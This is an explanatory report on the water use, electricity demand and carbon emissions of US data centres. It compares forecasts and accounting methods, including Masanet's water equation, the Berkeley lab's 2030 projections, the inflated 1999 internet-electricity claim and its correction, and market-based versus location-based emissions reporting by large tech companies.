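Dry cooling adds to this indirect use because it needs more electricity. Han and colleagues compare two Nevada sites that belong to one company and find that the mainly dry-cooled site has an annual PUE 6 to 10% higher than the site that relies heavily on evaporation. The gap is smaller than the 25 to 35% that companies cite, probably because those figures partly describe summer peaks, when dry cooling needs the most extra electricity.

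Dry cooling uses more electricity, so it saves water overall only if the extra water consumed by power plants is less than the water the site stops evaporating. Suppose a site with a PUE of 1.1 evaporates one litre per kilowatt-hour of computing. If dry cooling raises its electricity use by 10%, power plants consume an extra 0.2 litres, while the site saves one litre. But if the site was evaporating only 0.4 litres and dry cooling raises its electricity use by a third, power plants consume about 0.66 litres more, and total water consumption rises.

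Location also matters. Talukder and colleagues weight each litre by how scarce water is in the county and month in which it evaporates. By that measure, dry cooling is worthwhile mainly in very water-stressed regions, and only when it uses little extra electricity.

### Masanet's equation and his case for 2030

Analysts who estimate the water use of a whole country nearly always use some version of this equation:

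W = Σ (IT × WUE + IT × PUE × EWIF)

This formula applies the one Li and colleagues used for a single chatbot request to many data centres and adds up the results. W is the total in litres for one region and one kind of water use, such as withdrawal or consumption. IT is the electricity that the computing equipment uses, in kilowatt-hours. The summation sign (Σ) means that the analyst calculates the water use for each type of data centre in each period, then adds the results.

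Direct water use is IT electricity use × water usage effectiveness (WUE), and indirect water use is IT electricity use × power usage effectiveness (PUE) × the water intensity of the electricity supply (EWIF). All the values have to describe the same places, years and kinds of building. For example, dry-cooled sites can have a low WUE and evaporatively cooled sites a low PUE, but a building with both would be hard to find today, so an analyst should not combine the two values.

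Masanet shows that two analysts can reach very different estimates of water use when both take their inputs from published work on the United States. At 2.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, 612 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity comes to 1,530 billion litres of water.

| US data centres in 2030 | High case | Low case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity for computing (TWh) | 612 | 295 |
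| WUE (litres per kWh) | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| **Direct consumption (billion litres)** | 1,530 | 65 |
| PUE | 1.75 | 1.04 |
| EWIF (litres per kWh) | 7.6 | 1.11 |
| **Indirect consumption (billion litres)** | 8,140 | 341 |
| **Total (billion litres)** | 9,670 | 405 |

The high estimate of total water use is about 24 times the low one. The electricity forecasts, which people argue about most, differ only by a factor of two. Even with the same electricity forecast, the totals would differ more than elevenfold, because the high case assumes 15.8 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour of computing and the low case assumes 1.4.

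Neither case is a forecast, and both look unlikely. The EWIF of 7.6 is based on power plant data from 1995 to 2000. A WUE of 2.5 is more than four times the average for the twelve large operators in Han and colleagues' table, which is 0.57 when weighted by computing. In the low case, a PUE of 1.04 would require the average US data centre to be more efficient than the best of those twelve companies, which has a PUE of 1.08. Han and colleagues themselves project direct consumption of 60 to 110 billion gallons (roughly 230 to 420 billion litres) in 2030 if water use per unit of computing stays at its 2024 level.

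Masanet also scored the 31 studies from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong) on 14 practices he considers good. They scored highest, 2.5 on average, for stating which water they covered. Most disclosed their inputs, but more than half did not explain their choice of electricity or WUE values. Four in five studies of direct use relied on WUE values that did not clearly fit the places, years or cooling systems they studied. About half gave ranges or scenarios. He found no general improvement over time. Only four of the 13 studies from 2026 had passed peer review.

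These scores are the judgement of one reviewer, Masanet, who co-wrote at least two of the 31 studies, the Berkeley laboratory's reports of 2016 and 2024. But he published the scoring rules and his reason for each score, so others can check them.

### The hydropower problem

The studies scored worst, averaging 1.2, at explaining how they treated hydropower. Water evaporates from the reservoir behind a dam, and analysts have to decide how much of that loss to attribute to the electricity.

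Researchers estimating hydropower's water use can count all the evaporation from a reservoir (the gross method) or subtract what the land and river would have lost without the dam (the net method). They also have to divide the evaporation among the reservoir's uses, because many reservoirs also store irrigation water, control floods and provide recreation. For the same dams and weather, attributing all the gross evaporation to electricity gives a US factor of 84 litres per kilowatt-hour, while attributing an equal share of the net evaporation to electricity gives 4.32.

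*The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers in the AI Era* (Guidi and Dominici, 2026) estimates that 472 very large US data centres consume about 300 billion litres of water a year. Of this, 74 billion litres evaporate on site and 226 billion evaporate indirectly, at power plants and reservoirs. The estimate assumes that each kilowatt-hour of hydropower consumes 8 litres. When the paper sets this factor to zero, indirect consumption falls to 128 billion litres. The difference implies that these data centres get about 12 TWh a year from hydropower, so the total can be recalculated with other factors.

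| Hydropower factor (litres per kWh) | Indirect use (billion litres) | Direct and indirect use (billion litres) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 128 | 202 |
| 4.32 | 181 | 255 |
| 8 | 226 | 300 |
| 84 | 1,157 | 1,231 |

The same data centres appear to consume six times as much water with the highest factor as with none. A low factor is easier to defend for estimating how much water use a new data centre adds, because existing reservoirs lose most of the water anyway. Yet 85% of the studies that estimated indirect use did not explain their choice of factor, so readers usually cannot tell whether a large figure reflects power plants that use a lot of water or the factor chosen.

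### Golf courses, farms and households

There is strong evidence that data centres' direct water use is a small share of the US total. Han and colleagues report that irrigation and power plants each account for about 43% of US water withdrawals, which leaves less than 15% for everything else, including public water systems. If data centres take at most 1.1% of public supplies in 2030, as they project, their share of all withdrawals would be below 0.2%. Data centres would account for a larger share, 4 to 7%, of the water consumed by public systems' customers, because so much of the water they take evaporates.

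People often use comparisons to make such volumes vivid. Masanet found comparisons in 18 of the 31 studies and judged only seven to be reasonably like for like.

Google compares the water its data centres consume with the water golf courses use for irrigation. Plants and soil lose most irrigation water to the air, so the two measures are close to equivalent. But many golf courses use untreated or recycled water, while Google's data centres mostly use drinking water. Golf courses are also spread across the country, whereas a data centre takes its supply from one town.

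Comparing data centres with farms is useful for some water problems but not others. Crops, like cooling towers, evaporate much of the water they receive, and agriculture uses far more of it in total. A farmer who stops irrigating may leave more water in a river that a city also draws on, but this will not help a town whose treatment plant is too small.

Household comparisons are wrong more often. Guidi and Dominici compare their 300 billion litres to the annual residential consumption of a metropolitan area of two to three million people. That is roughly 270 to 410 litres per person per day, which is about what people take from the tap, not what they consume. If households consumed 12% of their supply, the average for public water customers other than data centres, the equivalent would be around 20 million people. But this larger number would alarm people for the wrong reason, because three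 quarters of the 300 billion litres is indirect use, which mostly isn't drinking water.

### Water stress

Local water shortages can be serious even where data centres use a small share of a country's water. Several groups have estimated how many data centres are in areas of water stress, where demand for water is high relative to supply. S&P Global estimates in *Beneath the surface* that 43% of 9,055 data centres worldwide have high exposure to water stress in the 2020s, rising to about 45% by the 2050s. Talukder and colleagues found that nearly 75% of 4,147 US sites face elevated stress in at least one month of the year. The Water Foundation reports that two thirds of data centre construction since 2022 has been in highly stressed areas.

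These percentages cover different sets of buildings and use different thresholds, and a one-month threshold is much easier to meet than an annual one. They also measure location rather than water use, so a dry-cooled site in a desert counts as exposed even if it takes almost no water from the local supply.

Guidi and Dominici found that data centres' direct water use overlaps with stressed river basins mostly in the western and south-central states, while the heaviest indirect use is often in the east. Three of the 24 grid regions account for 59% of indirect use. A county can protect its own supply by banning cooling towers, but indirect use depends on decisions about power plants. The map of direct use is less certain because the researchers had no readings from individual sites and applied the same WUE to all of them.

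Even a place with plenty of water can run short of treated water. Akinade and colleagues cite calculations that, during a drought, a standard 250-megawatt data centre would need about 43% of the available river flow at Phoenix, not counting the water the city imports, and almost none of it at The Dalles, Oregon. Yet Google takes a third of the municipal supply in The Dalles, and officials there want a bigger reservoir.

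*DEQ warns of data center impact on groundwater supply* (Scott, 2026) reported that Virginia's environmental regulator had found too little water in the aquifers east of Richmond for the large data centres that developers want to build. The same aquifers supply drinking water to hundreds of thousands of people.

### The hottest day

Annual totals also don't show peak demand, which matters most to a water utility because it has to build its treatment plants and pipes for the day of highest use. Homes and ordinary businesses use 1.5 to 2.5 times their average on that day, according to Akinade and colleagues. For data centres the ratio is often 6, and Han and colleagues found that it sometimes exceeds 10. At a ratio of 6, a site that averages 200,000 gallons a day could need 1.2 million on the hottest day of summer.

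Few towns have enough spare water capacity to meet a large data centre's peak demand. Han and colleagues estimate that 100 megawatts of computing with evaporative cooling generally needs a peak allocation of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day. In the latest national survey, from 2006, the average water system serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had 0.84 million gallons of daily treatment capacity unused on its busiest day. The researchers doubt that spare capacity has grown since then. In one Wisconsin town, a request for 1.2 million gallons a day led to upgrades that cost the developer more than $100 million.

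One study projects that US data centres will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity by 2030, and compares this with New York City's supply of about 1,000 million. The capacity figure is for peak demand, while New York's is an average. The study's projected withdrawals for 2030 average about 220 to 410 million gallons a day, or between a fifth and two fifths of New York's supply. The comparison is therefore a fair guide to how much capacity utilities may have to build, but not to how much water data centres will withdraw over the year.

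If operators cut their water use per unit of computing by 10% a year, the projected need for capacity would fall sharply, to between 227 and 604 million gallons a day. Masanet points out that operators could reduce the peaks further by filling on-site tanks in advance.

### Newton County, Georgia

Beverly and Jeff Morris live about 1,000 feet from a Meta data centre in Newton County and get their water from a private well. In July 2025, Tan reported in the New York Times article *Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door* that the couple's appliances failed and their taps slowed to a trickle after Meta broke ground in 2018. Jeff Morris traced the trouble to sediment. Three neighbours also had well problems. In 2026 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, took a jar of brown water to a hearing and said that the only difference between it and clean water was a data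 centre.

Cooling is very unlikely to have caused the damage. The problems began in 2018 or 2019, years before Meta finished the site in 2024, and Meta says that all its water comes from a local utility. The Morrises and three other families sued Meta in September 2026. They blame tree clearing, blasting and excavation for disturbing the aquifer, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia families sue Meta, accuse its data center of tainting their water* (2026). Any large construction project might do that, and Meta planned this one before the boom in generative AI.

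Nobody has publicly shown that the construction was responsible either. The timing and the number of affected wells suggest that it was, but a study that Meta commissioned is evidence against it. The Macon Melody's *Can construction cause sediment to settle in drinking water?* reports that Meta told CBS News the study had found an effect on the nearby well unlikely, given the area's topography and groundwater flow. In a statement carried by WSB-TV, Meta made the stronger claim that the study had found "no impact". The public authority that manages the industrial park did not test the wells before construction, so there is no baseline for comparison. The Environmental Protection Agency said that neither it nor the state regulates private wells.

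Reports of the case often conflate the damage to the wells with the amount of water data centres use. Fortune, for example, listed the damaged wells straight after the 355 million gallons that Google used in The Dalles in 2021. How much Meta takes from Newton County's public supply is a separate question, and published figures differ. The head of the county water authority told Tan that Meta accounted for about 10% of daily use, while WSB-TV reported 102,000 gallons a day, or about 2%. One figure may describe hot days and the other a yearly average, but neither report gives the basis for its figure.

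Proposed data centres would place a larger demand on the county's public water supply. By July 2025 nine companies had applied to build data centres in the county, some asking for up to 6 million gallons a day, more than the whole county used. The county was already on course for a water deficit by 2030, and its water authority was planning more than $250 million of upgrades to its recycling facilities. Water rates were due to rise by 33% over two years, although Tan's report does not establish how much of the increase data centres caused.

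## National electricity totals and forecasts

No US agency meters data centres as a group, and a federal survey of operators is still only planned, so the national total is an estimate. Smith and colleagues, at a laboratory funded by the Department of Energy, estimate that data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and forecast that they will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%. Their report, published in June 2026, was the lab's first major forecast for data centres under the second Trump administration, according to *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026).

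The totals cover all data centres except cryptocurrency mines. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which gets most of its funding from power companies, estimates in *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) that AI uses 15 to 25% of data centre electricity. That share of 192 TWh is 29 to 48 TWh, or about 1% of US electricity.

### From shipments to a national total

Smith and colleagues work from the bottom up, estimating how many machines are running, how much power each draws, and how much more the buildings use.

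1. **Shipments.** They buy data from the market research firms IDC and Omdia on how many servers and AI chips manufacturers ship each year. Server shipments rise from 5.9 million in 2024 to 10.6 million in 2030.
2. **Installed base.** The number of machines running in a year is last year's number, plus new shipments, minus retirements. The researchers retire an AI server after five years.
3. **Average power.** They start from the maximum power on the manufacturer's specification sheet and reduce it, because servers rarely work flat out. They assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its maximum, then average its idle and working power according to how much of the time it works.
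4. **Computing electricity.** They multiply the number of machines by their average power and by the 8,760 hours in a year, then add up the results for servers, storage and networking equipment.
5. **Building overhead.** They multiply by PUE to include cooling and electrical losses.

The main forecast has nearly 19 million AI servers running in 2030, each drawing about 2.1 kilowatts on average, based on the published totals. Together they draw 40 gigawatts (a gigawatt is a billion watts), or about 350 TWh over a year. The lab expects buildings with AI equipment to have a PUE of 1.136, which brings the total to about 400 TWh. Ordinary servers, storage and networks, with their own cooling, account for the rest of the 649 TWh.

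The third step has the least evidence behind it. In their previous report, in 2024, the researchers assumed that AI servers doing inference ran at 40% of capacity on average. Industry experts then told them the true level was much lower, because a company needs enough servers for its busiest hour and many of them are little used at other times. In the new report, the researchers assume 20% by 2030. Several experts supported the change, but almost no measured data is available yet to confirm it.

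Suppose a server with a maximum of 10 kilowatts draws 8 while working and 2 while idle. If it works 20% of the time, it averages 3.2 kilowatts, half of it used while idle. If it instead works 30% of the time and draws 3 kilowatts while idle, the average rises to 4.5 kilowatts, about 40% more.

### What moves the forecast for 2030

The researchers changed their assumptions one at a time, then pushed all of them in the same direction.

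| Change to the main forecast | Electricity in 2030 (TWh) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 649 | |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 | −11% |
| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 | −9% |
| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 | +2% |
| Inference servers work more and draw more when idle | 782 | +21% |
| Every assumption at its lowest | 521 | −20% |
| Every assumption at its highest | 843 | +30% |

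Idle power depends most on how companies run their inference servers. Operators may keep idle chips in a more active state so that they respond faster. Some experts thought idle power could reach half of the maximum, but a hardware architect at a large chip manufacturer supported the 20% used in the main forecast.

One assumption probably raises the forecast. The shipment data give only a world total for custom AI chips, the kind Google and Amazon design for themselves, and the researchers assign all of them to the United States. But Google rents out computing on its chips in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Hong Kong, so some of the electricity these chips use is consumed outside the United States.

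The range of 521 to 843 TWh assumes that current trends continue. Actual use could fall outside it if investment collapses, the grid cannot connect new data centers, or there is a breakthrough in computing. The shipment forecasts also change a good deal between editions. IDC has cut the number of AI chips it expects manufacturers to ship in 2030 by as much as half, but raised its revenue forecast, because it now expects the chips to be more powerful.

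The 11.8% share also depends on a forecast of total US electricity use from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability. That forecast implies that everything except data centres will use 24% more electricity in 2030 than in 2024. This would be much faster growth than in the recent past. According to EPRI, total US demand grew by only 0.8% a year from 2019 to 2024. If total use grew by 2% a year instead, the 649 TWh used by data centres would be about 14% of it.

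In EPRI's high scenario, data centres use 790 TWh in 2030, or 17% of US electricity. Smith and colleagues' highest case is 843 TWh but only 15.3% of US electricity, because they assume a larger national total. Terawatt-hours are therefore the safer unit for comparing forecasts.

NERC's forecast also affects how much of the growth people attribute to data centres. Data centres account for 33% of the growth between 2024 and 2030 in Smith and colleagues' figures. Slower growth in other electricity use would raise that share, even with the same number of servers.

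### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

The main forecast of 649 TWh equals an average of 74 gigawatts over the 8,760 hours in a year. Data centres use only about half of the grid capacity they request, so Smith and colleagues divide 74 by 0.5 to get 148 gigawatts of grid connections in 2030.

Multiplying those 148 gigawatts by the hours in a year would double the forecast to about 1,300 TWh, or 24% of the country's electricity. The 50% utilization rate is an estimate, and it can change without any new construction. In the scenario where inference servers work harder, the same buildings use 782 TWh, or about 60% of what their 148 gigawatts of connections could supply.

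The same confusion can arise within one organisation's publications. *Powering Intelligence*, a brief by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, puts EPRI's high scenario for 2030 at 132 gigawatts of computing capacity, while a slide presentation by EPRI (2026) puts it at 94 gigawatts. The scenario's 790 TWh averages 90 gigawatts over the year, so the 94 must be close to actual use. A reader comparing the two figures could easily, but wrongly, conclude that EPRI had cut its forecast by more than a quarter.

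Comparisons with households can hide the difference between a data centre's capacity and the electricity it uses. EPRI equates a data centre of 100 to 1,000 megawatts with 80,000 to 800,000 homes, or 1.25 kilowatts per home. An average US home draws about that much over the year, so the comparison is right only if the data centre runs at full capacity all year. EPRI warns in the same document that even peak demand is usually well below the stated maximum. A data centre that averaged half its capacity would use as much electricity as half that number of homes.

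Capacity is still the right measure for some purposes. An engineer sizing a substation needs to know the most power a site could draw, and a yearly total is of little help.

### How the forecasts compare

EPRI bases its scenarios on construction projects instead of chips. Its low scenario for 2030, about 380 TWh, assumes that most data centres already under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning will be operating by then. The high scenario, about 790 TWh, includes everything under construction or in advanced planning and 30% of the projects in early planning.

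Forecasts made with two methods and different data put US data centres' electricity use at between two and a little over four times its 2024 level. This is good evidence that use will grow a lot, but it doesn't establish how much. EPRI's estimates also include cryptocurrency mining, so the two ranges are not exactly comparable.

In 2024, EPRI forecast that data centres would use 4.6 to 9.1% of US electricity in 2030, according to WRI, an environmental research organisation. EPRI now forecasts 9 to 17% and attributes the increase mainly to a surge in projects over 18 months.

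Counting forecasts is a poor way to judge how much experts agree. One EPRI chart shows nine projections of US data centre electricity use, but six are EPRI's own scenarios from 2024 and 2026. The other three come from the Boston Consulting Group, the investment bank Jefferies and the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy.

In early 2025, the IEA forecast that US data centres would use about 430 TWh in 2030. Smith and colleagues' figure is about 50% higher, although the two groups use broadly similar methods. They attribute the gap to different assumptions about future shipments of servers and AI chips.

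IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts global data centre electricity use at 485 TWh in 2025 and 950 TWh in 2030, when it would be about 3% of the world's electricity. The agency's annual outlook in November 2026 put the 2030 figure at roughly 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

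The global and US forecasts are difficult to reconcile. Smith and colleagues' growth rates put US data centres at about 234 TWh in 2025, a little under half of the IEA's world total. Their forecast of 649 TWh for 2030 would be nearly two thirds of the IEA's 1,000 TWh. The United States would then add more than 400 TWh in five years, while the rest of the world added only about 100. That is possible, but it is more likely that the US forecast is too high or the global one too low. Someone who wants the American share to look alarming can still divide the US forecast by the global one.

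Shares in individual states can be far higher. Data centres already use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity. EPRI's FAQ forecasts that this share will reach 41 to 59% by 2030, and the brief by Blanford and colleagues forecasts 39 to 57%.

### Requests for power that may never be used

Utilities make their own forecasts, partly from interconnection requests. A developer that wants power quickly may apply to several utilities for the same project and build wherever it gets the first good offer. If each utility adds the project to its forecast, it appears several times in the national total. Some applicants have no tenant or financing yet and hope that a place in the queue will raise the value of their land.

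Suppose a company plans one 500-megawatt campus and applies for power in three states. The requests total 1,500 megawatts. If the campus draws half its capacity on average, it will use 250 megawatts, a sixth of the amount requested.

The consultancy London Economics International (2025) added up load forecasts from grid operators across the United States, estimated how much electricity each AI chip needs, and concluded that the world's factories could not supply enough chips for all the data centres in the forecasts. This check is useful because a developer can file the same project in several places, so load forecasts may count it more than once. However, the check depends on forecasts of chip production, which have also undergone large revisions.

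The IEA used satellite images to follow US data centre projects that plan to generate their own power from gas, and found that around one fifth had started clearing land or building. Some of the others may be at an earlier stage. But the IEA expects that some announced projects will not go ahead, whereas a total that counts every project at full size assumes that they all will. It also finds that operators often request larger connections than they need at first, then fill the buildings with servers over time.

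Several groups benefit from high forecasts. A regulated US utility earns a return on the money it invests in power plants and lines, so higher expected demand supports a larger investment plan. Gas suppliers and turbine makers can expect more orders, and owners of old coal plants gain an argument for keeping them open. Developers can show investors a long list of projects. AI companies can cite the forecasts to ask for faster permits, while their opponents can cite them to argue for stopping data center construction.

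These motives don't show that a particular forecast is too high. A grid planner who underestimates demand risks blackouts, and so has an honest reason to plan for more than the most likely demand. But the incentives make it harder to remove doubtful projects. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reported that special tariffs for large customers and other measures against speculative projects were taking shape, but were complicated in part by how utilities make their profits.

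### The internet and coal in 1999

An inflated estimate of computers' electricity use reached a US presidential campaign more than two decades before ChatGPT. On 31 May 1999, Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber, a columnist at the magazine, and Mark Mills, a technology analyst. They claimed that the internet used 290 TWh a year, about 8% of US electricity, and that all computers and chips, including their manufacture, used about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade. Coal then produced 56% of the country's electricity, and Huber and Mills presented it as the fuel of the digital age, claiming that a lump was burned every time someone ordered a book online.

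*Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprinted the article and the quarrel that followed. Lovins, an advocate of energy efficiency, pointed out that Mills was science adviser to the Greening Earth Society, which Lovins called a propaganda arm of a coal group, the Western Fuels Association. Mills confirmed that the society had sponsored part of the research. The sponsorship was a reason to check the figures, but it did not show that they were wrong.

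Huber and Mills assumed that a typical personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts. They wrote that 12 hours of use a week came to about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, although at 1,000 watts it comes to only 624. In a letter to Forbes, researchers from Berkeley Lab, the Environmental Protection Agency and an electronics industry association replied that a computer and monitor used about 150 watts.

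The lab then reviewed Mills's underlying report item by item in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* (Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues, 1999), replacing his assumptions with measurements where it had them.

| Equipment | Mills (TWh a year) | Berkeley Lab (TWh a year) | Main correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kilowatts each instead of 250 |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | One server hosts several websites |
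| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Electricity calculated from minutes of calls |
| Office computers | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts for most machines instead of 1,000 |
| Home computers | 31 | 5 | 200 watts, and fewer hours online |

Including smaller items, Mills's total was 295 TWh. The corrections cut it by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1% of US electricity. Two of his errors resemble current ones. He assumed each website had its own server, much as a sum of grid requests can count one project several times. He also used figures close to the equipment's maximum power draw, although machines typically draw a third to a half of their rated power.

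Koomey and colleagues called their results preliminary and did not examine the forecast that half the grid would serve the digital economy. Mills supported his case with a federal survey in which computers in commercial buildings used the equivalent of 4% of national electricity in 1995, and the number of machines had grown quickly since then.

A fuller count in 2001 found that all office equipment in the United States, including network equipment, used about 2% of the country's electricity, according to the lab's page *Energy End-Use Forecasting*. The lab warned against comparing this directly with Mills's 8%, because its own count was not limited to the internet. Mills had also included telephone exchanges and factories. Without those two items, his figure would still have been about 6%, even though it covered a narrower set of computers than the lab's count.

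The claim kept spreading after it was corrected. Mills testified to Congress in February 2000, and that year he and Huber repeated their case in a widely read Wall Street Journal article, according to the chronology in Koomey's *Wild claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die*. Interactive Week reported that George W. Bush, then running for president, told a crowd in Michigan that the equipment needed to power the internet consumed 8% of US electricity, as part of an argument for more energy production. The magazine also found the number in reports by investment banks and gas companies. *The Computer and the Dynamo*, in American Scientist, looked for the number's source and traced every lead back to Huber and Mills, though its many appearances could look like independent confirmation.

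Ten years later, Lewis (2009), in *Mark Mills*, suggested on a free-market blog that the spread of electronic devices had proved Mills right. Electronics had multiplied, but Mills's forecast was for half of the country's electricity. Even around 2017, US data centres used only 60 to 80 TWh, while half would have been nearly 2,000 TWh.

### The correction of 2020

In the 2010s, some analysts took an old estimate of data centres' electricity use and scaled it up in line with internet traffic or demand for computing. Their results suggested that global use had doubled in a decade and might triple or quadruple in the next. In 2020 Eric Masanet and four colleagues, some of them from Berkeley Lab, corrected these estimates in Science with one based on the equipment in use. They found that the world's data centres had consumed about 205 TWh in 2018, roughly 1% of global electricity and only 6% more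 than in 2010, although the amount of computing had grown by 550% over the same period.

Computing rose to 6.5 times its earlier level while electricity use rose by 6%, so each unit of computing needed about 84% less electricity than before. Servers had become more efficient, and software let one machine do work that had once needed several. Companies had also moved their computing from small server rooms into large data centres that used much less electricity for cooling. The analysts who scaled up old figures had left out most of these savings.

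### How the present growth differs

The laboratory that cut the 1999 figure to an eighth now estimates rapid growth using the same bottom-up approach. Its researchers also helped show that global use was nearly flat in the 2010s, so today's forecasts will not necessarily fail in the same way as those corrected in 1999 and 2020. The laboratory puts the rise in US data centre electricity use at 14% from 2023 to 2024, 22% in the following year and 29% from 2025 to 2026. Globally, the IEA estimates that use grew by 17% in 2025, and by 50% in data centres that focus on AI.

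Data centres also have less left to save by cutting overhead such as cooling, which helped hold down their electricity use in the 2010s. AI data centres already have a PUE (total electricity use divided by the computing equipment's use) of about 1.145 in Smith and colleagues' model, so eliminating overhead would save only 13%. Chips continue to do more computing per unit of energy, but companies are adding computing faster than efficiency improves.

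According to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, electricity demand in advanced economies was roughly flat from 2015 to 2020, but these countries produced almost a fifth of the world's demand growth in 2025. The US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, expects data centres and new manufacturing to raise national electricity use by 2% in 2026 and again in 2027, according to Walton (2026) in *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*.

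That forecast offers a rough check on Smith and colleagues, whose growth rates imply that data centres will use about 68 TWh more in 2026 than in 2025. A 2% rise in all US electricity use is a little over 80 TWh, so the data centre increase would leave very little for new factories or anything else. Their figure for 2026 may therefore be somewhat high, but the forecast national rise is large enough to include a large increase from data centres, which was not the case when total demand was flat.

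The figures for 2030 are much less reliable than those for the next year or two. Chip buyers order six months to two years ahead, and beyond that the shipment data Smith and colleagues rely on are forecasts of what companies will want. The IEA expects the shortage of memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. It therefore considers the more extreme forecasts for the next few years less likely, but thinks demand after 2030 could exceed its central projection if investment removes the bottlenecks.

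## Carbon emissions and claims of climate benefit

The emissions from a data centre's electricity depend on which power plants generate it. A coal plant emits about 1,000 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and an efficient gas plant about 400, while wind, solar and nuclear plants emit almost none while running. Estimated emissions are the electricity used times a carbon intensity (the emissions per kilowatt-hour), and most of the argument is about which intensity to use.

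The choice of site alone can change the emissions from AI use severalfold. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* puts the difference between US grid regions at more than fivefold. Llopis-Garcia cites a study in which changing the region altered one training job's emissions 3.7-fold, while changing the hour of the day altered them by at most 8%.

### The same electricity, three carbon figures

A data centre with a 100-megawatt connection that averages half its capacity uses 438,000 megawatt-hours a year. Its emissions can be estimated by assuming that its electricity is typical of Google's. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* for Alphabet, Google's parent company, gives 44 million megawatt-hours of energy use in 2025, nearly all of it electricity. The associated emissions were 15.1 million tonnes (344 grams per kilowatt-hour) based on the average mix of the local grids,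 or 2.8 million tonnes (64 grams per kilowatt-hour) after credit for clean power that Alphabet had bought.

Neither figure measures how much emissions change when a new data centre connects to the grid. Wind farms and nuclear reactors usually already produce all they can, so grid operators tend to meet extra demand by turning up gas or coal plants. Analysts call the plants that respond "marginal plants".

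| Method | Grams per kWh | Tonnes a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average mix of the local grids | 344 | 151,000 |
| Marginal plants, if all are efficient gas plants | 400 | 175,000 |
| Market-based, after contracts and certificates | 64 | 28,000 |

The marginal figure is the least certain. It would be about 438,000 tonnes if coal plants met the extra demand, and close to zero if otherwise idle wind farms did. It can also differ greatly from the average. A grid that gets 80% of its power from dams and reactors and 20% from gas has an average carbon intensity of 80 grams per kilowatt-hour, but a new data centre there may still add 400 grams for each kilowatt-hour it uses.

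Over several years, new demand also changes which plants companies build or close. The marginal figure then depends on whether the data centre leads to a new gas plant or to solar panels and batteries. This figure is the right one for judging whether a new data centre raises emissions, but calculating it requires a model of what would have happened without the data centre, which an auditor can't check against a meter. The average is easier to check and works well for dividing a grid's existing emissions among its customers.

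### Contracts and certificates

In the United States, a renewable power plant earns a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates, and its owner can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. A company in Virginia can run on power from a local grid with many gas plants, buy certificates from a wind farm in Texas, and report zero emissions for the electricity those certificates cover. If the wind farm would have run anyway, the purchase lowers the company's reported emissions without reducing actual emissions.

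A power purchase agreement probably does more to reduce emissions than buying certificates from plants that already exist. The buyer commits to a plant's output for many years, often before it is built, and the developer can borrow against that commitment. Some of these plants, however, would have been built without the deal.

In February 2025 Microsoft stopped buying the cheaper kind of certificate, short-term ones sold without electricity. Its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2026) shows its market-based emissions from electricity rising from 0.26 million tonnes to 2.71 million in the year to June 2025. Emissions based on the local grids rose by only 21%, from 9.96 million to 12.03 million. If the market-based figure had also risen by 21%, it would have been about 0.31 million, so nearly all of the tenfold increase came from the change in purchasing.

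Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) describes the certificates the company gave up as "non-additional" and presents the change as a way to put money into new clean power. This is a reasonable defence of the higher emissions figure, but also an admission that the earlier, lower figures depended heavily on purchases that added no clean power.

Microsoft still reported that it matched 100% of its electricity with renewable energy that year. Its own contracts and generation covered 93%, and it counted the renewable share of local grids toward the rest. Alphabet uses a similar definition and also reports 100%. So a company can truthfully claim to match all its electricity with renewables and still report millions of tonnes of emissions from that electricity.

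Certificates can also lead to double counting. If one company claims a wind farm's output, other users of the grid should exclude that output from their averages. Alphabet acknowledges in its notes that full data for this adjustment exist only in Europe.

### What the four companies report

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard most large companies follow, divides emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers fuel a company burns itself, scope 2 covers the electricity it buys, and scope 3 covers its suppliers, customers and other indirect sources. Since 2015 the protocol has required companies with clean power contracts to calculate scope 2 on both a location and a market basis.

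The Amazon figures below come from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* for Amazon, and the Meta figures come from Meta's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* (2025). They cover each company's entire operations, including Amazon's warehouses.

| Company | Period | Location-based scope 2 (million tonnes) | Market-based scope 2 (million tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 2025 | 21.82 | 3.74 |
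| Google (Alphabet) | 2025 | 15.15 | 2.82 |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | 12.03 | 2.71 |
| Meta | 2024 | 5.97 | 0.001 |

According to Axios, Google's June 2026 environmental report showed that its electricity demand rose 37% in a year and its total emissions rose 18%, the company's largest annual increase so far, while emissions from electricity fell 3%. The 3% fall is based on market-based accounting. In Brandt (2026), *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, the company's sustainability chief listed a 2% cut in operational emissions among the year's highlights.

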